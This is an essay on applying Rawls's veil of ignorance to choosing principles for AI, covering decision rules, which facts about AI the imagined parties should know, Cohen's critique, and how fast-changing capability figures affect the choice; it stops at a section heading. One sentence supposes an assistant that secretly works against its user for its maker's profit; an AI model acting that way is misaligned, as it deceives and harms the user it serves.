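# What Parties Choosing AI Principles Behind a Veil of Ignorance Should Know

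## The veil of ignorance and its use for AI

The veil of ignorance is a thought experiment in political philosophy that asks which rules people would agree on for their society if none of them knew what place they would hold in it. The best-known version is by the philosopher John Rawls, who used it in *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1999; first published in 1971 and later revised) to defend principles that protect individual liberty and favour the worst-off. The economist John Harsanyi had used a similar device in the 1950s but arrived at a form of utilitarianism.

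Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have since borrowed the idea. It is attractive because people disagree about values, often deeply, and a small number of companies and governments decide how the most capable AI systems behave. Behind the veil, nobody can tilt the principles in their own favour. But Rawls and Harsanyi reached different results in large part because they let their imagined choosers know different things. Anyone who applies the veil to AI also has to decide what the choosers know, and there are many more facts to consider.

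### The original position

Rawls called the imagined situation the original position and the choosers in it the parties. The parties agree, once and for all, on principles for the main institutions of their society, such as the constitution, the economic system and the law of property. Rawls used the original position to work out what follows from conditions on fair agreement that he thought his readers already accepted.

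Each party looks after one person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* entry, Rawls compared the parties to trustees in later writings. A trustee may not give up a beneficiary's interests to please another trustee, and the parties likewise make no sacrifices for one another. They also feel no envy, so a party would not accept a loss merely so that others had less as well. Rawls likened them to players who want as many points as possible and do not care about winning.

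A trustee who knows nothing of a person's religion, ambitions or tastes cannot easily tell what would be good for that person. Rawls's answer was a list of primary goods, which people have reason to want whatever else they want. They are people's basic rights and freedoms, their opportunities and powers, their money and property, and what Rawls called the social bases of self-respect. The last are the features of institutions that give people confidence that others respect them and that their aims are worth pursuing. The parties can safely try to get more of these goods, because people who may turn out not to want a large share, perhaps for religious reasons, are not forced to take it.

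The parties choose from a list of candidate principles that Rawls takes from the history of philosophy, comparing them in pairs until one remains. The list includes several versions of utilitarianism, which ranks arrangements by the well-being they produce; perfectionism, which ranks them by how far they promote human excellence; mixed views; and Rawls's own principles. Every candidate must meet formal conditions: it must contain no proper names, apply to everyone, rank conflicting claims, and serve as a public and final standard. These conditions rule out a principle such as "everyone shall serve my interests" even without the veil. Rawls also conceded that his argument depends on the list, so a different list would need a different argument.

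### Why ignorance makes the choice fair

Rawls illustrates the veil of ignorance with taxes. A man who knew he was wealthy might find it rational to propose that taxes for welfare measures are unjust, and if he knew he was poor, he would most likely propose the opposite. But his wealth has no bearing on whether the taxes are just. If he didn't know whether he was rich or poor, he would have to judge the taxes by how they affect people in every position, because he might occupy any of them.

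The Stanford entry makes the same point by comparison with John Locke, whose seventeenth-century social contract is made by people who know everything about themselves. Locke's parties start with equal political rights. Yet women, and men without enough property, could rationally trade those rights away to gain the benefits of political society, leaving a constitution under which only a small class of propertied men votes and holds office. Rawls blamed the starting point, because people who know they are in a strong position can hold out for better terms.

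Parties behind the veil have no basis for bargaining. A party who threatened to block agreement would not know which principles to demand in return, and a coalition would not know how to favour its own members. Since the parties also share the same information and the same kind of aims, an argument that convinces one of them convinces all. Rawls concluded that one can treat the agreement as the decision of a single person picked at random. This simplification turns a question about bargaining into one about rational choice with limited information.

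Critics have asked why an agreement that nobody made should bind anybody. On Rawls's account, the agreement shows people what their existing convictions about fairness commit them to and creates no new obligations. Someone who rejects those convictions can therefore reject the result.

Another objection is that real people cannot forget who they are. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, notes that a wealthy person reasoning behind the veil still has a lifetime's experience of being wealthy, and asks whether a large language model, which has no class, race or biography, might come closer to Rawls's imagined chooser. Neuman adds that such a model still reflects the biases of its training text and of the people who tuned it. But on Rawls's view, people can enter the original position without literally forgetting anything, as long as they offer no reason that depends on an excluded fact.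 A committee can follow that rule, and an outsider can check whether it did.

### What Rawls hides and what he reveals

Rawls's parties do not know the class, social status, intelligence, strength or other natural abilities of the people they represent. Nor do they know those people's values, religion or plans for life. Rawls also withholds psychological traits such as optimism and aversion to risk, so no party can defend a cautious or bold choice by appealing to temperament.

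Rawls's veil hides more than impartiality between neighbours seems to require. The parties do not know their own society's economic and political situation or the level of civilisation it has reached. They also do not know which generation they belong to, because questions of justice arise between generations too, such as how much to save and how far to conserve natural resources.

The parties still know a large body of general facts, meaning widely accepted findings about people, societies and nature. They understand politics, economic theory, the basis of social organisation and the laws of human psychology. Rawls placed no limit in principle on this knowledge, since principles of justice have to suit the kind of cooperation they regulate. If psychology shows that people would never come to support a principle, even in a society that lived by it, the parties should count that against the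 principle. The only particular facts they know about their own society are that goods are moderately scarce and that people make conflicting claims on them.

Rawls qualified this generosity. Other things being equal, he preferred a public conception of justice that rests on simpler general facts and does not depend on elaborate calculation, because citizens have to be able to follow the grounds for it. He gave the point only a paragraph in 1971, but it matters more for AI, where many of the relevant facts are technical.

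### Harsanyi's thin veil, and two meanings of "thick"

Harsanyi's veil hides only which person the chooser will be. The chooser knows the society, its history and what everyone in it wants, and assumes an equal chance of being anyone in it. Philosophers call this a thin veil and Rawls's, which hides much more, a thick one.

| Fact | Rawls's thick veil | Harsanyi's thin veil |
|---|---|---|
| Which person one is | Hidden | Hidden |
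| The chance of being each person | Hidden | Known, and equal for all |
| What people in the society want | Hidden | Known |
| The society's wealth, politics and history | Hidden | Known |
| General facts about people and societies | Known | Known |

The terms "thick" and "thin" are confusing because writers use them for two of these differences. Kurtulmuş (2012), in *Uncertainty behind the veil of ignorance*, calls a veil "thick" if it keeps the parties from knowing how likely they are to end up in any given person's place. Meadon (2009), in *Evaluating the Veil*, calls a veil thin if it hides only facts about individuals and thick if it also hides facts about society. Meadon argues that Rawls's own method permits only this kind of thin veil, and that it still leads to broadly Rawlsian principles.

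The two usages pick out the same veil in Rawls's case, since he hid everything at issue, but they can pick out different veils in other cases. Suppose the parties learn that their society has a comfortable group and a destitute group, but not how large either is. They then know something about society but still have no odds of being in either group. Or suppose they learn that they have an equal chance of being any person, but nothing about how people live. They still have no odds of being destitute, because they do not know how many people are destitute. The odds of being in a position depend on both the number of people in it and the chance of being each person. It is therefore safest to use "thicker" simply for a veil that hides more, and to name the hidden fact.

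### Two decision rules and two principles

A single chooser with limited information needs some rule for deciding. The simplest candidates are expected utility and maximin. To apply expected utility, the chooser multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option, and takes the option with the highest total. Maximin tells the chooser to take the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The numbers in this example stand for how well people's lives go:

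- Under arrangement A, nine people in ten live at level 100 and the tenth lives at level 10.
- Under arrangement B, everyone lives at level 60.

A chooser with an equal chance of being anyone can expect 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 10 = 91 from A and 60 from B, and so would choose A to maximise expected utility. A chooser using maximin would compare only the worst positions, 10 in A and 60 in B, and choose B. That choice would be the same if one person in a thousand, not one in ten, lived at level 10, although A's expected value would rise to 99.91.

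The figure of 91 is also the average well-being under A, because expected utility equals average well-being when every person's place is equally likely. Maximising one's own expected utility then means maximising average well-being, which is the principle of average utilitarianism. Neuman therefore concludes that hiding people's identities does not by itself establish any priority for the worst-off.

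Economists say that a person chooses under risk when the probabilities are known and under uncertainty when they are not. Harsanyi's chooser faces risk, while Rawls's parties face uncertainty and cannot calculate an expected utility without guessing the probabilities. Rawls thought they should reason by maximin because the choice is irrevocable and the stakes are high. Philosophers still dispute both his view and the assumption of equal chances, which *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* rejects as untenable.

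This reasoning leads the parties to Rawls's two principles of justice. The first guarantees each person the same basic liberties, including freedom of conscience and speech, the vote, and the protections of the rule of law. The second permits social and economic inequalities only if everyone has a fair opportunity to reach the better positions and the inequalities work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged group. This last requirement is the difference principle. Liberty takes precedence over opportunity, and opportunity over the difference principle, so a society may not restrict poor people's freedom of speech to raise their incomes.

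### Gabriel's proposal for AI

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, applied the veil of ignorance to the question of what values AI systems should follow in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He argues that even if someone discovered the true moral theory, evidence and reason would not persuade everybody of it, and building powerful technology around it would impose one group's values on the rest. He looks instead for a fair way to choose values. The veil of ignorance is one of three he considers. The others are building on values that already have wide support, such as human rights, and combining people's actual opinions by voting or a similar procedure.

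Gabriel asks which principles people would choose to regulate AI if they did not know who they were or what belief system they held. He expects the answer to vary with the kind of AI, and notes that the parties would need a clearer picture of the technology than anyone had in 2020. Still, he thinks that some principles would probably win support across many kinds:

- AI should be safe, with a low risk of accident and misuse.
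- AI should not take actions that benefit nobody.
- People should have opportunities to control AI, for the sake of safety and because the parties value their own autonomy. Gabriel puts this forward more tentatively.
- The gap between those who gain from AI and those who lose by it should not be large. A strong version would require AI to bring the greatest benefit to the least well-off, which Gabriel applies to the whole world.

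These proposals depend on the veil to very different degrees. Hardly anyone needs to forget their identity to oppose actions that benefit nobody. Safety is a little more contentious, and the veil is useful there, because a firm that knew it would profit from a hasty release might accept risks that fall on others.

Gabriel supports the proposal about gaps by pointing out that the parties do not know their wealth or social standing. Harsanyi's chooser does not know these things either, yet would take arrangement A, which leaves one person in ten far below the rest. A utilitarian would still oppose many inequalities of income, because an extra dollar usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one, but would accept a large gap wherever it raised average well-being. The veil therefore needs an added premise to support the egalitarian or prioritarian principles that Gabriel has in mind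 (a prioritarian gives extra weight to benefits for people who have less). That premise could be ignorance of the odds together with a cautious decision rule, or a separate argument about what people owe one another.

### What principles for AI can cover

Gabriel's list also mixes principles with different subjects. Some govern how a system behaves, such as whether an assistant may help its user deceive a third person, or when it should stop and ask. Others govern what firms and states may do, such as how much testing must come before a release, or whether the police may use a given system. A third group concerns how people share the benefits, through prices, taxes, ownership or access. Safety appears in the first two groups and needs different wording in each, because a rule that a machine must follow during a conversation is quite different from a rule that a regulator must enforce.

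Rawls wrote his principles for the basic institutions of a society. Rules for firms and states, and for sharing the benefits of AI, are fairly close to that subject, but rules for a machine's conduct are further from it, so a case for them cannot simply cite his conclusions. The kind of rule also affects what the parties would find useful to know. To choose rules of conduct for a system, they would want some idea of what it can do and how it tends to fail. To choose rules for sharing its benefits, they would want to know how much there will be to share and who is likely to go without.

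Rawls's summary of the original position includes a table of variations that lists full information and partial knowledge as alternatives to the veil of ignorance. He wrote that as the circumstances differ, "correspondingly different principles are accepted". Whoever sets up a choice of principles for AI must stipulate what the parties know about the technology, the odds, the dangers and their own place in events. Which of these facts should the parties have, and how does knowing them change the principles they choose?

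## How to decide whether a fact should be hidden

Rawls gave reasons for hiding some kinds of fact and revealing others, but no single rule for deciding which to hide. We can draw four tests from these reasons, which a designer, meaning whoever sets up the choice, can apply to any fact about AI.

### Could a party use the fact to favour itself?

Rawls's tax example shows how people who know their wealth could tailor principles to it. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* applies the same reasoning to other hidden facts. For instance, a chooser who knew their society might pick principles that improve that society in particular.

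Suppose a party knows that they represent a novelist whose books a company used to train a language model. They would probably favour a rule requiring developers to pay for the text they use. A party whose client had never published anything but used the model every day would probably oppose the rule, since payment might make the model more expensive. The designer should hide both clients' situations, so that neither party knows their own connection to the issue. The parties can still safely know that developers train language models on text that other people wrote, and that some of those people object.

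Designers also need to check facts in combination. A client's country and occupation may each look harmless, but in a country with only one AI company, the two together could identify the client's employer. A fact that all the parties share can also favour all of them at the expense of someone who has no representative. For example, parties who know that they are contemporaries could agree to save nothing for later generations, and Rawls had to add a further condition to prevent this.

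### Do the parties need it to tell the options apart?

Some philosophers have held that the most basic moral principles must be valid in every possible world, whatever the laws of nature or psychology. Rawls called this "the ethics of creation", because it would suit a god deciding which world to make. He objected that parties who knew nothing about themselves or their world could not decide anything. They need to know roughly what each principle would lead to.

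Suppose software that screens welfare claims for fraud has two settings. Out of 10,000 claims, the strict setting wrongly flags 200 honest people and misses 20 frauds, while the lenient setting wrongly flags 20 and misses 200. Parties who know only that the software makes both kinds of mistake cannot tell the settings apart. If they do not know that reducing one kind of mistake tends to increase the other, they will ask for fewer of both. To choose between a principle that puts innocent claimants first and one that puts public money first, they need to know that this trade-off exists and roughly how large it is. They do not need to know which company makes the software or which city uses it.

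Which facts the parties need depends on the principles they are choosing between. If every candidate principle banned automated screening, its error rates would make no difference to the choice. The designer therefore has to settle the list of principles before deciding what the parties should know. It is also sensible to reveal only as much detail as the parties need to compare the principles, because extra detail gives them more chances to recognise themselves.

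### Do ordinary scientific methods support it?

Rawls required that the general facts the parties rely on be true and sufficiently general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes them as relatively uncontroversial laws and generalisations that natural and social scientists accept. Its examples include the theory of evolution, which some religious believers dispute. So the agreement that matters is among scientists, and public doubt or a company's denial is not enough to exclude a finding.

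A forecast that AI will replace most office work within ten years does not pass this test, because researchers disagree about it. The parties can still know about the disagreement, and they might then choose a principle that works either way, such as a guaranteed income that takes effect if the jobs disappear. Rawls reasoned similarly about liberty. Utilitarians usually reply to worries about slavery by saying that it would not maximise happiness in societies as they actually work. Rawls thought the parties would rather secure their liberties directly than leave them to "uncertain and speculative actuarial calculations". Estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe raise the same difficulty, with more at stake.

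If designers wait for consensus among researchers before telling the parties a fact, the parties may learn only about the AI systems of a few years ago. AI changes quickly, and a finding can be true and important for some time before most researchers accept it. Developers also hold some of the best evidence about their own systems, and outsiders cannot always check it.

### Would it bring in what the principles have to judge?

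Principles of justice are supposed to assess both existing institutions and the desires people form under them. According to the Stanford entry, this is a main reason for Rawls's thick veil. Its example is the racially prejudiced preferences that people acquire in a segregated society. A procedure that weighs everyone's preferences equally will count the prejudiced ones too, so the laws it recommends will reflect the segregation that produced them.

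Suppose most employees say in a survey that they do not mind AI software monitoring their work. If every employer in an industry uses such software, and refusing it means losing one's job, people may well stop minding, or stop saying so. Parties who took the survey as a reason to permit monitoring would be relying on answers that monitoring itself may have produced. It would be safer to tell them a general fact about psychology, that people often get used to conditions they cannot change, which gives them a reason to be careful with such surveys.

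Harsanyi's chooser, who knows what everyone wants, would take the survey into account. This has some merit, since it would be odd for rules for AI assistants to ignore what users want from them. But even if the survey is hidden, people's wishes can still matter after the parties choose. For example, the parties might agree that employees must have a real opportunity to refuse monitoring, and each employee could then decide whether to refuse.

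### When the tests conflict

Suppose only a few companies can afford to train the most capable AI systems. Parties choosing between a licensing scheme for large developers and a right of public access to AI need to know this, because it affects what either scheme would achieve. But it is also an existing arrangement that the principles should be used to judge. Parties who took it for granted might focus on how the companies should behave and never ask whether so few should own the technology.

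The designer can try to split the fact in two. The parties can know that training a very capable system takes enormous resources, because that would also be true under public ownership. The designer can hide the fact that private companies currently own most of those resources. However, the two parts can't be fully separated, because the cost of training depends partly on patents, energy subsidies and the price of chips, which principles of justice might also change. The designer could postpone such facts to a later stage of the choice. Otherwise the designer has to accept either some bias or a less definite result.

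According to the Stanford entry, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objects that the parties' choice is indeterminate, because several reasonable principles may remain and the parties have no basis behind the veil for choosing between them. A related objection is that people cannot choose rationally without knowing their own deepest aims. The entry replies that the parties can still rank many arrangements by the primary goods they provide. But this does not guarantee that a single arrangement will rank highest. Besides Rawls's principles, the entry mentions average utilitarianism and a view Lara Buchak defended in 2017, which gives extra weight to the worst-off without making their position as good as possible. These principles can lead to quite different ways of sharing the gains from AI.

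Rawls argued that if the parties knew everything and still had to be unanimous, they could settle only a few obvious cases. So revealing too much can keep the parties from reaching a definite answer, as can hiding too much.

Using the veil only to rule principles out avoids part of the problem. In *On the Meta-ethical Status of Constructivism*, Ronzoni and Valentini defend constructivism, the view that principles are valid because a suitable procedure would select them. They concede that different procedures will give different answers to some questions, but expect the procedures to agree in rejecting some principles, such as one that permits torture for fun. Similarly, parties who could not agree on how to share the gains from AI might still reject an assistant that secretly works against its user to increase its maker's profits. A designer can report which principles the parties rejected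 and which remain, without claiming that the parties settled on one.

### Choosing the veil to get the wanted result

If different veils lead to different principles, a designer can start with a favourite principle and look for a veil that produces it. Rawls seems to invite the charge of doing this, since he wrote that the original position should be defined "so that we get the desired solution". If the designer's moral judgments determine the veil, the resulting principles may only reflect those judgments.

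Robert Nozick, who thought that whatever results from free exchange under a minimal state is just, complained that the original position excludes his theory from the start. Estlund (2016), in *G. A. Cohen's critique of the original position*, partly answers this complaint by arguing that the premises of any valid argument lead to its conclusion, so excluding a rival theory is not a fault in itself. A critic must object to one of the premises without assuming their own theory. Someone who opposes hiding a fact about AI should therefore give a reason other than disliking the principle that results.

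Rawls's own reply is reflective equilibrium, the state people reach by adjusting principles, the choice situation and their firm moral judgments until they fit together. The designer starts with weak conditions that most people accept, works out which principles follow, and compares those principles with people's firm judgments. If they clash, the designer can change the conditions or give up the judgment, and then tries again.

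For example, suppose the parties know how large each ethnic group is and choose a principle that lets hospitals use whichever diagnostic system helps the most patients. Suppose also that this system fails badly for one small group. Many people would find this unjust. The designer might respond by hiding the sizes of the groups, reasoning that a group's claim to decent care should not depend on its size. But if every alternative system is worse for the small group too, people might instead reconsider their judgment that the result is unjust.

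This procedure permits adjustments that look a lot like rigging, but each condition needs its own reason, and the designer has to apply that reason in other cases. A designer who hides group sizes in the hospital case, but reveals them in another case where they help a favoured principle, has to explain why the cases differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Further Topics on the Original Position* notes that Rawls left the final assessment to "you and me", the actual people considering the theory, rather than to the parties. He had hoped that the argument from the original position could eventually be strictly deductive, but later accepted that it depends on judgment about the balance of reasons, so checking a veil also takes judgment.

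Reflective equilibrium also works less well for algorithms than for social justice in general. Rawls could rely on settled convictions, such as that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust, but people have fewer settled convictions about algorithms. Those who have thought hard about the subject disagree about whether it is worse for fraud software to accuse an honest claimant or to miss a fraud, and how much worse. They also disagree about how much accuracy to give up when a system's mistakes fall unevenly on two groups and could be evened out. Many people have not thought about these questions at all. Because these judgments are so unsettled, a designer can adjust them to fit almost any veil. It is better to test the result against firm convictions from outside the field, for instance that nobody should lose their income over an accusation they had no chance to answer.

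### Cohen's argument that basic principles do not rest on facts

In "Facts and Principles" (2003), the political philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that the most basic principles do not depend on facts at all. This is a more radical problem for the four tests, which help to decide which facts principles of justice should depend on and so rest on the assumption that these principles properly depend on facts.

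Ronzoni and Valentini set out G. A. Cohen's example. Someone believes that people should keep their promises, because people can pursue their projects safely only if others keep their promises. That fact presumably supports the principle because we ought to help people pursue their projects. This second principle would still hold if promises made no difference to anyone's projects. It may depend on another fact, such as that people need projects to be happy, but then a third principle, that we should promote people's happiness, explains why that fact matters.

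Cohen thought that the chain must end in a principle that rests on no facts. An endless chain would require an infinite supply of principles, and a person who could never finish it would not know why they held the first one. He argued only that if some principles rest on facts, there must be others that do not, and he did not claim to have shown that any basic principle is true.

Likewise, a rule that AI developers must test a system before release depends on the fact that tests find dangerous faults. The rule is based on a more general principle that developers should not expose people to dangers they could easily prevent, which would still hold if the tests turned out to be useless.

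Cohen combined this thesis with a distinction between principles of justice and rules of regulation. As Estlund explains it, people adopt rules of regulation for many reasons, including cost and stability as well as justice. They consult principles of justice when choosing these rules, but do not adopt the principles themselves. One of Cohen's examples, which Estlund simplifies, is compensation for storm damage. One scheme compensates everyone in full, which is unfair to homeowners who paid to protect their houses while their neighbours did nothing. A second makes everyone pay for the first $200 of damage themselves, which discourages carelessness, but only crudely. A third investigates how careful each owner was and compensates them accordingly, at great expense. Cohen held that the third is the most just, but that parties in the original position would choose the second if the investigations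 were expensive enough.

Suppose the parties choosing principles for AI learn that safety audits are expensive and that small developers cannot afford them. They might require audits only from large developers. This could be a sensible rule, but someone injured by a small developer's system has as good a complaint as someone injured by a large developer's. On Cohen's view, the parties have mistaken a compromise between justice and cost for justice itself. If he is right, parties who use facts about AI to choose principles are choosing rules of regulation.

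### The constructivist reply

One reply accepts the argument but denies that it does much damage. Estlund suggests that a follower of Rawls can simply state a deeper principle: institutions should satisfy whatever principles the parties would choose in the original position, given whatever the facts turn out to be. This principle does not rest on the facts about human life, though it specifies how to use them. Pogge draws a similar distinction between facts that a principle mentions in its content and facts that must hold for it to apply. Adding the deeper principle leaves the content of Rawls's two principles unchanged, as Cohen acknowledged.

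Ronzoni and Valentini argue that the most basic principle may be a methodological requirement not to build a theory on assumptions that go beyond what we can plausibly claim to know. Since nobody has settled whether there are moral facts independent of what people think, they say we should justify principles through a procedure that does not assume any. Cohen had already objected that the original position treats people as free and equal, which is a moral commitment. Ronzoni and Valentini respond that people who cannot prove their moral views to one another must find rules that each can regard as justified, which makes equality a condition of justification. But the step from "I cannot prove that I am right" to "I owe you a justification" looks moral too. Ronzoni and Valentini claim to have shown only that Cohen's thesis about facts does not refute constructivists, not that constructivists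 can fully meet his challenge.

The objection about regulation is harder to set aside. Estlund grants that cost and stability will influence the parties, but thinks Cohen has not shown that these are foreign to justice. An account of justice can compare how people fare and also consider total cost, even though total cost involves no such comparison. Estlund also points out that Rawls's parties assume everyone will comply with the principles, so they are not choosing rules for any real society, where some people will not comply.

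People who write principles for AI usually want rules for real developers, some of whom will cheat, so Cohen's description fits them better than it fits Rawls. Their work may be just as useful, but they should be careful about what they call it. If small developers are exempt from audits because audits are expensive, the exemption should end if audits become cheap, but the reason for protecting people from unsafe systems remains.

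Another difficulty, which Estlund identifies, is that facts about wrongdoing can lead the parties to choose weaker principles. If they learn that developers will hide failed tests whatever the rules require, the parties may reject a duty to disclose as unworkable, and the developers would then benefit from their own dishonesty. One solution is to hide such facts from the parties while they choose principles, and to use the facts later when deciding on inspections and penalties.

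### A checklist

1. List the candidate principles, and then write the fact down in one sentence.
2. Hide any connection between the fact and the person a party represents. Check it together with everything else the parties know, and ask who has no representative.
3. Find two candidates that the parties could not tell apart without the fact. If there are none, leave it out. Otherwise use the least detailed version that separates them.
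4. If researchers dispute the fact, tell the parties about the dispute.
5. If the fact describes a current arrangement, a current desire or expected wrongdoing, look for a more general fact that would hold under other arrangements and use that.
6. If the parties need a fact that could also bias them, run the choice with it and without it, and report which principles survive both times.
7. Give a reason for hiding or revealing the fact that does not mention the principle you hope to get, and apply the same reason to similar facts.
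8. Record which facts each chosen principle depends on, so that other people can revise it when those facts change.

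## Whether the parties know what AI can do

These tests are hard to apply to the capabilities of AI because, in section 24 of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls lets the parties know every general fact that affects their choice but hides the level of civilisation their society has reached. For example, "software can write a working computer program from a description in plain English" describes what a certain kind of machine can do, much as a law of psychology describes how people behave. But the parties could also infer a lot from it about a society that has such software, since no society had it fifty years ago.

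### A general fact or a particular one?

Rawls gives a fuller account of what the parties know in section 31. He distinguishes the basic laws of social theory and other sciences from "general facts about society", such as its size, economic development, institutions and natural environment. The parties know the laws but not these facts about their own society. They also do not know which kinds of society exist now or how often each kind has arisen. The puzzle arises because Rawls calls both the laws and the facts "general".

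Most claims about AI can be divided in the same way. For example, researchers have found that language models improve predictably as developers make them larger and train them with more text and computation. *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) attributes much of the recent progress in AI to this scaling. These "scaling laws" would hold in any society that trained such models, so the parties can know them. Rawls would hide how much computation the parties' own society can afford and what its best model can do this year, because these facts are part of its economic development.

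This doesn't fully remove the difficulty. Parties who know the scaling laws can infer that very capable machines are possible, even if they cannot tell whether anyone has built one. And Rawls could not have told his parties about these laws in 1971, because nobody had discovered them. This conflicts with his aim of keeping the information behind the veil the same at all times, so that people who enter the original position in different periods choose the same principles. Yet in section 82 he accepts that we have to rely on current knowledge and scientific consensus, and that the principles may change as established beliefs change. His example is that once people stop believing nature fixes everyone's rank in society, they have more reason to insist on equal liberties.

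The two passages are compatible if the veil determines which kinds of facts the parties know and science determines what those facts are. Designers in 1971 and 2026 would then follow the same rule but give the parties different information about machines. But principles based on the science of AI will probably need revising more often than Rawls expected of his own, because that science is young and changes quickly.

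### Why the parties need a picture of the technology

Gabriel thinks the parties need a picture of the technology. He describes three roles AI might play: a personal assistant, a service that companies own and sell to consumers, and a part of public systems such as education, healthcare and welfare. He argues that people would choose different principles for different forms of AI, just as they accept different principles for individuals, companies and states.

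Gabriel does not work out the principles for each role, but we can see why they would differ. For a personal assistant, the main question is how far it should serve its user when doing so harms someone else. A company that sells AI to consumers may earn more by keeping them online or steering them towards certain products, so the parties would want protection against that. A pupil or a benefit claimant usually cannot switch to another provider, which makes equal treatment and a right of appeal more important.

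Autonomy matters as well. Gabriel contrasts the assistant that remains a tool with systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. Such systems can reach a goal by methods that nobody specified. Holding the user responsible may be enough for a simple tool, but if a system chooses its own methods, the parties would also want to settle which actions are off limits, who can stop it, and who is responsible for unintended damage.

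Gabriel's roles describe how people use AI as well as what it can do. A society can decide not to use AI in schools, or not to let companies own it, and the principles should help guide those decisions. The parties should therefore learn that AI could fill each of these roles, without assuming that it will.

They also need to know which principles a machine can follow. Gabriel pointed out in 2020 that reinforcement learning has the same structure as utilitarianism, since both maximise a quantity, and that it might be harder to build a machine that reliably respects rights. He added that some moral theories require an agent to understand what a reason is, which most AI could not do at the time. In 2026, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar find strong evidence that language models can analyse moral questions, but call the models "deeply inconstant" in acting on their analysis. Parties with the 2026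 facts could take seriously a principle that they might have dismissed in 2020, such as one that requires a machine to weigh the reasons of everyone it affects, though they would probably want people to check how the machine applies it.

The parties should count it against a principle for a machine's conduct if developers cannot get any machine to follow it, just as they reject principles that people would never come to support. But a principle for developers is different, because if no one can yet build a machine that respects people's rights in some setting, the parties might conclude that nobody should use one there.

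### Four stipulations

There are at least four ways to handle facts about what AI can do: hide them from the parties, reveal the present facts, give the parties a range of possibilities, or release the facts in stages. We can compare these options by how each would affect a choice about courts that settle small disputes, such as claims for unpaid wages. One candidate principle requires a human judge to decide every case, while another requires courts to use either a judge or a machine, whichever decides more accurately.

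If the designer hides capabilities, the parties cannot tell what they would gain or lose under either principle. They would probably choose a more general one, such as a right to a fair hearing and to reasons for the decision. This principle could last for centuries, and it rules out some uses of AI, including systems that give no reasons. But it does not settle the dispute about judges and machines.

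Suppose instead the parties learn that judges now decide 6 cases in 100 wrongly and the best available system decides 12 wrongly. If they must pick one of the two principles, they have a good reason to require judges. A few years later a new system might decide only 3 in 100 wrongly, and people would lose wages because of a principle that was sensible when the parties chose it. Rawls's parties agree once and for all, so they cannot correct it. The principle about accuracy would have adapted to the new system, but parties thinking only of the present facts would have had little reason to notice this advantage.

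This is a serious problem because facts about AI expire quickly. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which appeared on 18 November, the company estimated how often its coding agents complete research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
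|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Parties who learned in March that agents failed at more than three-quarters of the shorter tasks would have had badly outdated information by October. Success rates also vary by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. AI therefore has no single level of capability that the parties could be told, and figures for research at one company are little help in predicting how well AI would settle a dispute over wages.

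New capabilities can also raise questions that the parties had no reason to consider before. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar describe an Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, which found serious security flaws in every major operating system and web browser and worked out how to exploit them, almost always without human guidance after the first instruction. In April 2026, Anthropic declined to release the model to the public because of the danger. The parties now have to ask who may decide to withhold a model, and who should have access to it in the meantime. Parties who knew only the facts of 2020 might have thought these questions too remote to settle.

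A range of possibilities goes out of date more slowly than a single estimate of what AI can do. The parties might know that machines could turn out to be much worse than judges, about as good, or much better, without knowing which. They would then look for a principle they could accept in all three cases. The principle about accuracy does fairly well, but the parties might add that anyone who loses can ask for an independent review, in case the measurements of accuracy are wrong.

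The designer still has to decide how wide the range should be. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects forecasts about work that could help set its limits. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, expects the price of labour to fall towards zero. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expects people to remain useful and even become more productive in the short term, but not in the long run. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who wants strict limits on AI, expects at least a large rise in inequality, and perhaps mass unemployment, faster than society can adjust. All three believe that AI will change work enormously, so a fair range must also include the possibility that they are wrong. A principle that works across such a wide range may be vague or very cautious. The parties' choice of principle also depends on whether they know how likely each possibility is.

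Releasing the facts in stages is more promising, because the parties can settle the general principles first and leave the details to people who know more. Rawls's book contains two models for this, a principle with a built-in condition and a sequence of choices in which the veil gradually lifts.

### Principles with conditions

Rawls's priority of liberty is conditional. Parties who accept it refuse to trade basic liberties for economic gains "whenever the basic liberties can be effectively established". Where social conditions make this impossible, a society may restrict liberties, but only as far as necessary to reach conditions in which it can lift the restrictions. The parties do not need to know whether their own society has reached these conditions, because they have agreed on what to do either way.

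Like the priority of liberty, a conditional principle for AI could include a requirement, a condition, and a limit on what anyone may do until the condition is met. For example, the parties might agree that if AI can diagnose common illnesses as accurately as doctors, at a cost their society can afford, then everyone must have access to such a diagnosis. Until then, a government may ration diagnosis, but it must work towards providing it to everyone.

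However, Rawls kept conditional principles off the parties' list, partly for simplicity. His other reason was that if different principles apply in different circumstances, an underlying principle must explain why, and the parties should choose that one. The priority of liberty survives this objection because a single idea explains both halves, that people's interest in liberty takes precedence once they have met their basic material needs. The principle about diagnosis also has an underlying idea, that a society should provide everyone with whatever basic healthcare it can afford. Rawls would presumably tell the parties to choose this idea and treat the principle about diagnosis as an application of it.

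Even so, agreeing on the application early has some advantage. Before a capability exists, few people know whether they will own it, lose their jobs to it or benefit from using it. Ordinary legislators therefore have some of the ignorance that the veil gives the parties, but they lose it once particular companies and professions have something to defend. A doctor may find it easier to accept the principle about diagnosis today than once a machine can diagnose as well as doctors.

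Somebody also has to decide whether the condition is met. A government that would rather not pay for universal diagnosis could keep insisting that the machines are not good enough, and a company selling them could claim too early that they are. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues say that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. A condition that depends on a score in one named test could therefore soon become useless. It would be better for somebody who does not profit from either answer to compare the machines, on real cases, with the doctors they might replace.

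### The four-stage sequence

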